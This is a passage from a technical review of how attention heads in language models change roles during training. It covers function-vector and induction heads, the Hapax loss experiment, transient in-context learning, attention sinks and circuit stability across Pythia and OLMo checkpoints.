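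Both conjectures treat FV heads as a single type, which later work makes doubtful. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate FV heads in three Pythia models on artificial rule-following tasks. Some heads, the "writers", supported the correct answer. Others, the "cancellers", worked against it, and removing them raised accuracy in all six rule settings. The cancellers could support the correct answer on another task. If a head raised the right answer's probability by 10 points on one task and lowered it by 10 on another, its average FV score over the two would be zero. Yin and Steinhardt's score is an average over many tasks, so it could miss such heads. However, the 2026 study chose its heads with its own interventions, so its list may not match theirs.

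Which heads count as function-vector (FV) heads also depends on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the heads of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, by the standard causal measure and by a measure that uses only the task-specific part of each head's output. The two top-ten lists share five or six heads. A head may therefore enter or leave the FV list between two checkpoints because of the chosen method.

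Some heads that are important for few-shot tasks are themselves a more abstract kind of induction head:

- Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word instead of the exact token. For *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), researchers took the output of FV heads from one translation prompt and inserted it into another, which could change the language of the answer. Doing the same with concept induction heads changed the meaning. Translation needs both, so ablating either type causes a similar drop in accuracy.
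- Function induction heads write an operation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the prompts show sums whose answers are all one too high. A circuit with the structure of an induction circuit picks up the "+1" from the examples, and several heads each supply a different piece of it. The researchers found similar circuits in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
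- Symbolic induction heads follow a pattern among positions, such as a third item that repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). An earlier study reported that these heads largely overlap with FV heads, with a correlation of 0.82.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) causally tests that overlap in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers summed the outputs of 29 FV heads on prompts with ten examples and added the result to prompts with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on the ABA rule and from 11% to 89% on ABB, while random vectors of the same size reduced it to 0.5%. When they then switched off the seven symbolic induction heads, ABA accuracy fell to 65% but ABB accuracy stayed at 89%. The function vector could therefore replace the output of these heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA.

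This suggests a third way to read the Pythia curves. A head that learns to match on meaning or position, instead of on identical tokens, would still perform a kind of induction, but it would score lower on repeated random tokens and higher on tasks. Testing this would require scoring heads at each checkpoint on both abstract and literal matching.

### Training a model with little reward for copying

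Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see how FV heads develop, which could decide between the conjectures. If induction is a necessary step, FV heads should form late or not at all.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came closest to running this experiment. They changed the training loss and left the heads alone. Their method, Hapax, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once, skips the loss at every position where the current token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same text. In "Ada Lovelace … Ada Lovelace", the model still reads the second "Lovelace" but isn't trained to predict it. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, on the Pile with Pythia's settings, and an ordinary model alongside it.

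| Measure | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens left out of the loss | 0% | 31.7% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score that exceeds 80% at some point | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks, step 19,900 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example shares the question's answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

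In the 34 tasks, the model has to produce the answer itself, such as the capital of a country after five examples with other countries. Hapax barely changed accuracy on them. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples and a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers all differed from the right one, the Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. On this stricter test, both models began to improve at similar points in training.

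A control experiment by Şahin and colleagues supports the view that the choice of positions matters. They trained another model, skipping the same number of positions at random. At step 5,000 it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, so losing a third of the training signal doesn't by itself prevent copying. Its loss on held-out text was close to the ordinary model's (2.70 against 2.67), while the Hapax model's was 3.76.

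FV heads still developed in the Hapax model, and ablating them still harmed few-shot accuracy. This counts against the strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which a model needs a burst of strong induction heads before it can form FV heads. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve without the burst in the Hapax run. This removes one argument for the conjecture, since the fact that accuracy begins to improve around the time induction heads appear doesn't show that one causes the other.

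The experiment does not rule out a weaker version of the claim, because Hapax reduced induction without eliminating it. One head still rose gradually over 1,800 steps to above 80%, and a model might need only one such head. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model, but some copying remained. The run also ended about 4,000 steps after Yin and Steinhardt saw FV heads emerge in Pythia, so it doesn't cover the long rise in FV scores that followed. The main comparison used one random seed, though two further pairs of runs on different hardware and a 2.8-billion-parameter comparison gave similar trends.

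Part of the remaining prefix matching may come from the starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model as it was before training. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of training. So some heads have a slight tendency to match prefixes from the start, once an earlier layer supplies the previous token. Previous-token heads would also form under Hapax, because they are useful for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word.

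The result also changes how to interpret the jump in the token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure on texts where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model then showed no jump, and its curve was not statistically different from the Hapax model's. Most of the sudden improvement therefore came from learning to copy.

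Neither model shows whether individual heads change roles in ordinary training. Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps, so one could track the induction and FV scores of each head that eventually becomes an FV head. If some FV heads in the Hapax run never had high induction scores, that would show that a head can become an FV head without first doing induction. It would not show that the FV heads in Pythia developed that way, because ordinary training does reward copying and a head can pass through any role that lowers the loss.

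Heads can also be traced in Kapl and colleagues' grown model, because each copied layer has a known ancestor. Its twelve strongest induction heads descend from only four heads of the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve descend from two heads that already had high induction scores before the model first grew, so induction can survive most of a run of 100 billion tokens. Six of the twelve strongest FV heads similarly descend from two ancestors. Counting how many FV heads share an ancestor with the induction heads would directly test the stepping-stone conjecture, at least for models that grow in this way.

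### In-context learning that appears and then fades

The Pythia heads change while few-shot accuracy keeps improving. Other researchers have studied whether in-context learning itself can disappear. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers of up to 18 layers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows eight images, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image that the model has to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth. Each character keeps its label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label of a matching image in the prompt or memorize which label goes with each character.

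Singh and colleagues tested the two strategies separately. To measure in-context learning, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence, so memorized labels were useless. To measure memorization, or in-weights learning, they used a ninth character that did not appear in the eight pairs.

In-context learning rose to a peak and then faded, while memorization slowly increased and the training loss continued to fall, so the fading was not visible in the loss alone. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the 2023 runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

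Several changes to the data or the model affected the outcome:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster fading |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower fading |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slower fading |
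| A few characters extremely common | Never appears |
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) | No fading within the run, unless the penalty is too strong |

These results suggest that the two strategies compete. A wider residual stream helped models trained on data that required memorization, but it gave no consistent help to models trained on data that required in-context learning. In-context learning therefore probably fades more slowly in wide models because the two strategies interfere less. Penalizing the weights of only the MLPs or only the image encoder reduced the fading, while penalizing only those of the attention layers did not. Earlier work had located memorized facts in MLPs, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning fades because memorization displaces it.

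### What replaces induction

A smaller model made it possible to look at the heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and only two image-label pairs before the final image. There were 12,800 characters with 20 images each. They used four tests:

| Test | What the prompt shows | What it measures |
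|---|---|---|
| In-context | Matching character, with labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Use of the pairs in the prompt |
| In-weights | Neither the matching character nor its label | Pure memorization |
| Context-constrained | The right label, attached to a different character | Memorization that needs the label in the prompt |
| Flip | Two familiar characters with their labels swapped | Which strategy dominates |

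Suppose that character A always had label 24 in training and character B always had 25. In the flip test, the prompt pairs A with 25 and B with 24, and the model then has to label A. A model that relies on the prompt answers 25, and one that relies on its training answers 24.

Early in training, in-context learning dominated. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, and the balance gradually shifted until the model consistently gave the label from training. It could do this only if that label was somewhere in the prompt. Even in a run 16 times as long, its accuracy on the pure memorization test was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. In this strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, the model remembers which label belongs to a character and uses that memory to pick a label from the prompt, whatever character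 is next to that label.

At that stage, the second-layer heads attend from the final image to the remembered label and copy it. A one-layer model can learn this kind of gap pattern, "… 24 … A" followed by "24", which multigram heads store, but the two-layer model still relied on its first layer. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Removing its contribution to the values had a similar effect, but removing its contribution to the queries lowered accuracy only to 95.4%.

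#### The second layer stays and the first layer changes

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, but the first layer changes. While in-context learning dominates, first-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it, as previous-token heads do. Later they attend from each label to itself. In the flip test, the key at label 25 initially contains information about A, the character before it, so a query for A matches that key. After the change, the key at label 24 contains the information that 24 was A's label in training, so the query matches that key instead. Singh and colleagues think that the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, but they found this hard to verify directly.

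They tested the claim by mixing weights from different checkpoints. Combining the first layer from each earlier checkpoint with the final second layer reproduced the model's behaviour at nearly every point after the initial jump, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the second layer take its later values, the behaviour stopped changing, so the second layer hardly affects the switch.

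The second-layer heads' own weights barely changed in any way that mattered, but their induction scores would fall, because the heads first attend to the label that the prompt pairs with the character and later to the label from training. A researcher relying on those scores would wrongly conclude that the heads had changed roles. Similarly, a fall in a Pythia head's induction score might reflect a change in the previous-token head that supplies its keys, and researchers can't distinguish this from a change in the head itself using only scores from separate checkpoints.

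#### Why in-context learning appears at all

The shared second layer may explain why in-context learning appears first even though the model ends up preferring the other strategy. Singh and colleagues randomized the labels from one sequence to the next so that only in-context learning could work, and the network stayed on a long plateau. They then gave a new network the second layer from the end of the ordinary run, by which point the model no longer used in-context learning, and the new network learned the task quickly. So the circuit that eventually replaces in-context learning also supplies most of what in-context learning needs.

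A stricter version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the inserted weights worked only because in-context learning had shaped them earlier. The researchers trained a model on data that allowed only the context-constrained strategy, then inserted its second layer from various checkpoints into new networks. Weights from about 10 million to 32 million sequences into training helped a new network learn from context. Earlier weights weren't developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized. When the researchers switched a model with a fully formed context-constrained strategy to data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning never appeared.

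They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reproduced it with a small extension of the toy model from their clamping experiments:

L = (|abc − a\*b\*c\*|² + μ) × |dbc − d\*b\*c\*|² + α|ad|²

Each letter stands for a vector, a product such as abc combines three of them, and an asterisk marks the target value. Here b and c represent the shared second layer, a represents the first layer's previous-token behaviour, and d represents that layer's attention to the label itself. The last term penalizes having a and d at the same time.

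If the model has fully learned in-context learning, a is at its target and d is zero. The first bracket is then μ, which the researchers set to 0.1, and the second factor is about 1 on their normalized scale, so the loss is about 0.1. If the model has fully learned the other strategy, the loss is zero. The vector a is faster to learn because it has 20 numbers and d has 160, so it appears first. Later d grows, and the last term pushes a back to zero. If μ is 0, both solutions have zero loss, and the one learned faster stays.

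### What makes in-context learning persist

The toy model predicts that in-context learning will last if it predicts as well as the strategy it competes with. In-context learning is at a disadvantage in the character task because it has to match the final image to a different drawing of the same character, whereas the remembered label is always the same. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by showing exactly the same image in the prompt and at the end, and in-context learning persisted.

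The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs and eight pairs per sequence. In-context learning fades much more slowly in this setup, and the comparison run hadn't fully lost it by the end. The evidence that the change worked is that the run with identical images showed no sign of a decline.

Kapl and colleagues reproduced the fading in the 2023 task and found that it also depends on how a model gets its depth. Their grown and looped models kept more in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer model but memorized fewer labels. The grown model ended up much like the four-layer model it started from, so it may have inherited that model's balance between in-context learning and memorization. When they changed the labels in every sequence, which made memorization useless, all the models reached nearly 100% accuracy, with the 12-layer one getting there last.

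### From character labels to language

None of the work covered here reports a comparable loss of in-context learning in ordinary language-model pretraining. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy rises gradually through the whole Pythia run, and in Olsson and colleagues' models the token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats once it has formed. The 2023 study didn't include a language model, although in-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMA models.

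Several properties of text and of language model training should slow or prevent the fading. Text has many distinct words with a skewed distribution, and both conditions delayed the fading in the 2023 experiments. Language models also usually train with weight decay, which resembles the penalty that preserved in-context learning in those experiments. More importantly, a repeated name usually consists of exactly the same tokens, which resembles the case in which the images matched. In the 2025 task, each character had been the final image about 1,600 times by the end of the period when the strategies coexisted (20 million sequences divided by 12,800 characters). A model has far fewer chances to memorize a surname that occurs in a single document, so copying remains the only way to predict it.

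Few-shot tasks are less protected, because their examples resemble the question but aren't identical to it. The ordinary model in the Hapax study may show something like the context-constrained strategy. On three tasks that classify whole sentences, its accuracy was 39% when the right label could appear among the examples and 5% when it couldn't. Either picking from the labels in the prompt or copying a common label without understanding the sentence would produce this drop, and the accuracy figures can't be used to tell which happened.

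The details of the two-layer circuit are less likely to transfer. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, in-context learning emerged with learned position embeddings but not with the rotary embeddings that Pythia uses. Larger networks don't need learned position embeddings for this. When the researchers added MLPs and reduced the number of images per character to five, in-context learning faded and then came back, so even the direction of the final change depends on the setup.

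Researchers could apply weight swapping between checkpoints to a Pythia head that changes from induction to FV. They could run the final version of the head on inputs from an early checkpoint, and the early version on inputs from the final one. If the early head shows its induction pattern only with early inputs, the layers below it caused the change. A mismatch between the two checkpoints' residual streams could also disrupt the head, as happened in the clamping experiments when frozen layers from one random initialization were combined with new layers from another. The test would therefore need unrelated heads as controls.

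## Which heads keep their roles in billion-parameter models

Yin and Steinhardt examined the earlier behavior of the heads that ranked highest at the end of training, which misses any head that was strong early and then dropped out of the ranking. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu tested every head at each sampled checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Two-thirds of the final induction heads appear within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, but so do strong induction heads that later lose the induction pattern. The early and final sets share only about a third of their heads.

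### How varied a head's output is

Xu ran each model on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Somewhere in each sequence, a token B follows a token A, and A appears again at the end, where an induction head should attend to B. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity ratio for B exceeds 50.

A selectivity ratio detects only the patterns that the researcher thought of in advance. Xu also uses the participation ratio, which needs no target. It measures roughly how many directions a head's output spreads over. To compute it, Xu collects the head's output at the last token of all 2,000 sequences in a matrix with one row per sequence. The singular values σ_i of this matrix give the size of the output along each of its main directions. Then

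p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

If the head produces the same output for every sequence, PR is 1. If the outputs spread evenly over 20 directions, PR is 20. If 90% of the squared size lies along one direction and 10% along another, PR is 1.4. The quantity usually called PR is 1/Σp_i², which gives the same values in the first two cases and 1.2 in the last. The head lists for the six small models that learned different circuits for a memory test come from the same measure as the one used here.

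To rank heads over a whole run, Xu adds up PR − 1 across checkpoints, weighting each by how much the logarithm of the token count has grown. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, explains why this sum works better than the difference between a head's highest and lowest PR. First-layer heads in Pythia start with a PR of about 60, because random weights spread their attention over the whole sequence, and then fall to between 2 and 30. Ranking by the difference would put these heads near the top because of their high PR before training.

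PR can rise before a head shows any induction pattern. For head 4:4 of Pythia 1B (layers and heads count from zero), the strongest induction head at the end of training, the two measures develop like this:

| Tokens | PR | Induction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

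Xu concludes that PR leads the induction ratio by a factor of about 12 in tokens. But head 4:4 could have crossed the induction threshold at any time between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the lead may be as small as a factor of two. In the other nine final induction heads that Xu checked, PR was no lower than usual at or before the crossing. These results don't show that PR predicts induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, head 4:4 had a varied output but attended to the induction target less than to an average position, so it was probably doing something else. In these models, general-purpose heads from the first two layers and attention sinks are among the heads with the highest summed PR, ahead of the induction heads.

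### Induction heads first, attention sinks later

Xu gives the first checkpoint at which each model reaches a set of milestones. A head counts as an attention sink here if its highest ratio is for the first token and exceeds 30.

| Milestone (billions of tokens) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% of heads are sinks | 80 | 264 | 104 |
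| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% of heads are sinks | Never | 264 | 1,677 |

The number of training tokens grows by a factor of 11.5 in OLMo and 21 in OLMoE from when the third induction head appears to when half the heads are sinks. Xu therefore treats the formation of the induction circuit and the spread of sinks as separate events.

The size of the gap between induction heads and sinks depends on which milestones are compared. OLMoE already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint (20 billion tokens), so they formed earlier, by an unknown margin. By then 3.5% of its heads were also sinks, so there is no visible gap between the first induction heads and the first sinks. The two also appear at the same checkpoint in Pythia. The separation is clearest in OLMo, which has three induction heads and no sinks at 23 billion tokens.

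Xu's paper gives conflicting dates for OLMo's first sinks and induction heads. Its counts for each layer show no sinks until 117 billion tokens, but another passage puts the first one at 10 billion. The dates for the first induction heads range from 2 to 10 billion tokens. Pythia's earliest token counts conflict too. Its training uses about 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 64 comes after 134 million tokens. The table tracking head 4:4 has the matching value, but the list of checkpoints has 67 million. That list also contains 26 checkpoints, although the paper describes 30 runs. The Pythia error concerns steps before any induction head had formed, so it doesn't change the order of events. The conflicting dates for OLMo matter more, because the claim of two separate events relies heavily on that model.

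#### What counts as a sink

A head reaches the cut-off of 30 with only about 10% of its attention on the first token, which is less than the term "attention sink" suggests. It can still move a lot of information from other tokens, especially since the value vector at the first token tends to be small. This would explain why some heads that Xu counts as sinks also have a high PR, which an idle head should not have. The final shares of 58% in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE are therefore not estimates of how many heads do nothing.

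#### The layers where sinks form

No head in the first two layers became a sink in any of the three models. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink" in 2024, had seen the same absence of early sinks in a fully trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In Xu's checkpoints, the early layers lack sinks throughout training. In Pythia, the first four layers have none.

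Sinks also don't spread from the bottom layers up. In OLMoE, they are present in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13 at 20 billion training tokens but reach layer 2 only at about 2,500 billion. In OLMo, layer 2 has none until 264 billion tokens. Induction heads and sinks both occur in the middle layers, and every layer with an induction head also has at least one sink.

Xu calls the gap in the first two layers architectural and suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information between positions. The gap in the first layer may have a simpler explanation. All three models encode position as the distance between two tokens, so a first-layer head can't recognize the start of a text unless a special token marks it. Heads in later layers can, because only the first token had nothing but itself to attend to, and this leaves a trace in its residual stream. This doesn't explain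 the gap in the second layer, whose heads could already read that trace.

### How much of the early circuit survives

Xu compares two lists of induction heads, one from the first checkpoint at which any head passes the threshold and one from the final checkpoint. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, is 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

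Very different histories can produce the same overlap. Suppose the early and final lists each have two heads, and one head is on both. The lists contain three different heads, so the overlap is 1/3, and half of the early circuit is gone. Now suppose the early list has only one head, which keeps its role, and two others join it. The overlap is again 1/3, but no head has lost its role.

Xu doesn't print the head counts behind the three overlaps, but these counts reproduce them and fit the paper's other figures:

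| Model | Early heads | Final heads | On both lists | Left | Joined | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Pythia and OLMoE replaced heads, while OLMo mostly added them. Comparing only the first and last lists can miss heads that join and leave in between. OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and three at the end, but one of the final three passed the threshold only at the final checkpoint. At least one of the earlier three must therefore have dropped off the list, although Xu describes OLMo as a model in which heads join and none leave.

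The overlap seems to conflict with another of Xu's results, that two-thirds of each final circuit had appeared by 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2% of training), 10 billion in OLMo (0.3%) and 41 billion in OLMoE (0.8%). But those figures measure recall, the share of final heads that an early search would find, and don't count heads that later leave the circuit. A search of Pythia at 6 billion tokens would find two of the three final heads, along with three that don't last. Researchers could use an early checkpoint to find most of a circuit, as Xu suggests, but more than half of the heads they found would be temporary.

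The last heads join the list much later. Pythia's list contains every head in its final list by 80 billion tokens, OLMoE's by 1,677 billion and OLMo's only at the end of training. Some of these late heads were weak for most of the run. The ratio for OLMoE's head 9:8 rose from 25 to 165, while the ratio for OLMo's head 12:8 rose from 1 to 56, barely enough to be listed.

#### How much depends on the cut-off

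These lists are so short that a single head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot. Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The choice of threshold can't explain the largest changes. The ratios of two of OLMoE's early heads, 7:15 and 6:1, fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, meaning the share of their attention on the target fell from nearly 40% to about 1%. Pythia's head 5:7 is less clear, since its ratio fell from 164 to about 50 and it could still be doing some induction.

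In a companion paper, Xu separately tested whether the cut-off of 50 captures the heads that matter. For each model, Xu removed all heads above each of several thresholds and measured the loss of accuracy on the induction test. In Pythia, the three heads above 50 account for 94% of the largest loss, and Xu considers the full circuit to be the six heads above 30. In OLMo, the two heads above 100 are enough, so the late arrival of head 12:8 probably changed little. But OLMo answered only 1% of the 2,000 test sequences correctly, or 20 of them, so a 5% difference in the effect of an ablation would be a single sequence. That is too little evidence for choosing a threshold.

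### Where the fading heads go

A head that stops attending to the induction target might still contribute to induction, or it might have left the circuit. Xu tested this by removing groups of heads and measuring the change in accuracy on the same random-token test. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Heads removed | Early change | Final change | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
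| Pythia 1B | Three that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | The final circuit | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | All that faded | −10.3 | −4.0 | Negative |
| OLMoE | 6:1, which became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | 10:2, which became a sink | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Those that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | Negative |

The z value is each final change minus the average change from removing random heads in the same layers (the controls), divided by the controls' standard deviation. For the OLMoE head that detected duplicates throughout training, the controls had a standard deviation of 0.48, so its z is about −5.6. With so few controls, the standard deviation is uncertain, and a z of −2.9 is weaker evidence than it would be with hundreds of controls.

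The heads that faded became either sinks or duplicate-token heads. Pythia's three became sinks, and although they had been essential early in training, removing them at the end did no harm. OLMoE's head 10:2 also became a sink and stopped mattering. OLMoE's other two, 7:15 and 6:1, became duplicate-token heads, and removing 6:1 alone eliminated about two-thirds of the model's remaining accuracy.

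The change to duplicate detection is a small shift in attention. At the final A, head 6:1 used to attend to B, and now it attends to the earlier A, one position to the left. Xu infers that the head moved from copying the answer to an earlier step of the same circuit, locating the previous occurrence. The effects of removing heads support this reading. Removing the late-joining heads lowers accuracy by 4.3 points and removing the faded heads lowers it by 4.0, both close to the model's entire accuracy of 4.8%. If the two groups did the same work independently, neither removal would do so much damage, so they seem more likely to perform separate steps that the model needs together.

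To confirm it, Xu would have to patch the path from head 6:1 to the later induction heads. Xu also didn't examine why the head changed. If the previous-token signal in its keys weakened, the same query could start to match the earlier A itself, turning an induction head into a duplicate-token head with little change to its own weights. Similarly, in the character-labelling task, a change in the first layer altered what the second-layer heads attended to.

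#### What the induction test can't detect

The final accuracies are low. Pythia answered 81 of 2,000 sequences correctly (4.05%), so the 3.8 points lost with the final circuit are about 76 sequences. The 0.3-point improvement after removing the three former induction heads is about six sequences and could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy must have been higher early in training, at least 10.2%, because removing the three heads then lowered it by 10.2 points. Pythia's accuracy on this test therefore more than halved between the two checkpoints, and OLMoE's did too. Accuracy on the test that Xu used was not stable, though Xu may be right that induction in general stays stable while the heads that provide it change.

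One possible reason is that the test gives the model only one repeated token to match, the final A, and everything else is random. The ordinary billion-parameter model in the Hapax study repeated whole random sequences with 93.7% accuracy early in training. A model that has learned to wait for a longer match before copying would do worse on Xu's sequences but could still be better at copying real text. In that case, some of the early heads might have faded because matching on one token stopped being useful.

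The label "inert" also applies only to this test. Xu's six classes don't include FV heads, although some of Pythia's early induction heads became FV heads. A prompt of random tokens contains no task for an FV head to encode, so the head might attend mostly to the first token and look like a sink. Removing it wouldn't affect induction but could reduce few-shot accuracy. Xu would have to measure the FV scores of the "retired" heads to find out how many are FV heads.

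The rule that a head's fate determines its importance is based on four heads that became sinks and two that became duplicate-token heads. Only one of the duplicate-token heads was removed on its own. Heads became duplicate-token heads in only one model, so Xu does not claim that this fate is specific to mixture-of-experts models.

#### Sinks accumulate

Xu found no head that stopped being a sink at any threshold in any model. At the stricter threshold, the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

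Other types did change. OLMoE had 37 heads that attended to the current token when that class first formed and 44 at the end of training. By then, 22 of the original heads had left the class and 29 others had joined. The initial and final sets shared 15 of 66 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.23. In the two dense models, only a few heads left the previous-token and current-token classes.

Xu doesn't explain why sinks are permanent. A head that writes little into the residual stream might also receive a weak training signal, which would make its role hard to change. The pattern could also depend partly on the measurement, since a head that attends to the first token on random text may do something else on ordinary text.

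The study covers only one run of each model, so which heads changed roles is probably due to chance, as it was in the six small models. The broader result, that strong induction heads can lose the induction pattern, occurred in two of the three runs and is harder to dismiss. The study is a single-author preprint, and its internal inconsistencies make an independent repeat with closely spaced checkpoints especially worthwhile.

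### An algorithm that outlasts its heads

If individual heads change, how a model solves a task might change too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the whole training run of 300 billion tokens.

The study uses four simple tasks. The main one is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the other three, the model should produce a pronoun of the right gender, a year later than a given one, or a verb that agrees with its subject.

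To find the circuit for a task at a given checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between heads and MLPs matters:

1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to".
2. They used gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would change if one connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
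3. They kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance, up to a limit of 5% of all connections.

#### Heads that hand over their jobs

In the 160-million-parameter model, Tigges and colleagues followed up to five heads of each type. One type was the name-mover head, which attends to the right name and copies it. Head 4:6 took on this role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Head 5:9 was the main successor head, a type that makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It faded near the end of training as head 11:0 grew stronger in the same role. Performance on the tasks stayed steady.

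Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, the tendency of later heads to compensate when an earlier one stops working, might help produce this exchange. They didn't test it, and ordinary training could have the same effect. When a head weakens, the loss on its task rises a little, and gradient descent then strengthens any other head that can reduce that loss. The timing of the handover from 5:9 to 11:0 fits both explanations.

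#### Three steps that stay the same

They then worked out how the 160-million-parameter model identifies the indirect object at the end of training. It takes three steps:

1. Induction heads respond to the second "John". In some of the larger models, duplicate-token heads help.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name has appeared twice, so that later heads can avoid it.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

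Path patching can measure how much of each step's effect passes through heads of the expected type. This share is the effect of damaging those heads divided by the effect of damaging every head that could influence the same point. It stayed above 70% for the last step and was generally above 50% for the other two. Once the circuit had formed, the shares changed little in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when the heads themselves changed.

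This supports the claim that an algorithm can persist while its heads are replaced. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so the test doesn't assume that the same heads are involved. But it can only detect large changes. The first step counts any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score as the expected type, so a head that switched from induction to duplicate detection, as OLMoE's 6:1 did, would leave that measure unchanged. A share of 50% also leaves half of the effect to heads that fit none of the types, and their behavior could change during training without affecting the result.

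All the Pythia models trained on the same texts, and the detailed check covers one task that small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that tasks with several possible solutions might give a different result. The character-labelling task did, as small transformers replaced in-context learning with another method.

#### How much of a whole circuit changes

The four circuits became more similar to their final versions during training, but the overlap fluctuated between checkpoints. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Larger models had steadier circuits with more components. When Tigges and colleagues weighted the connections by importance, the overlap with the final circuit rose more smoothly. Much of the change was therefore in connections that matter little, which can enter or leave a circuit when the point at which it meets the 80% target shifts slightly.

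That is a useful comparison for Xu's figure of a third. A list of heads above a fixed ratio counts a weak head that joined late as much as a dominant one. Weighting each head by its effect on accuracy would show how much of that effect moved to different heads. For Pythia, the early list would still lose a lot of its weight, because the three heads that left it once accounted for at least 10 points of accuracy.

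### Induction heads copied into new layers

Heads can also keep their roles when the network around them changes greatly. For example, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in Kapl and colleagues' grown model descend from two early ones.

According to the training schedule, the model first grows from four layers to eight after about 2,760 steps, or 6.5 billion tokens. The copied heads start with the same weights and optimizer running averages as the originals, but they sit in different layers and read different inputs. The originals and copies then train independently for another 93 billion tokens.

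The early growth steps briefly lowered the model's induction scores, which recovered with further training. One of the two ancestors, head 2:10, still scored high at the end but fell outside the top twelve, while three of its copies were in it. Two of the top twelve came from other ancestors, which had low scores, and developed induction later.

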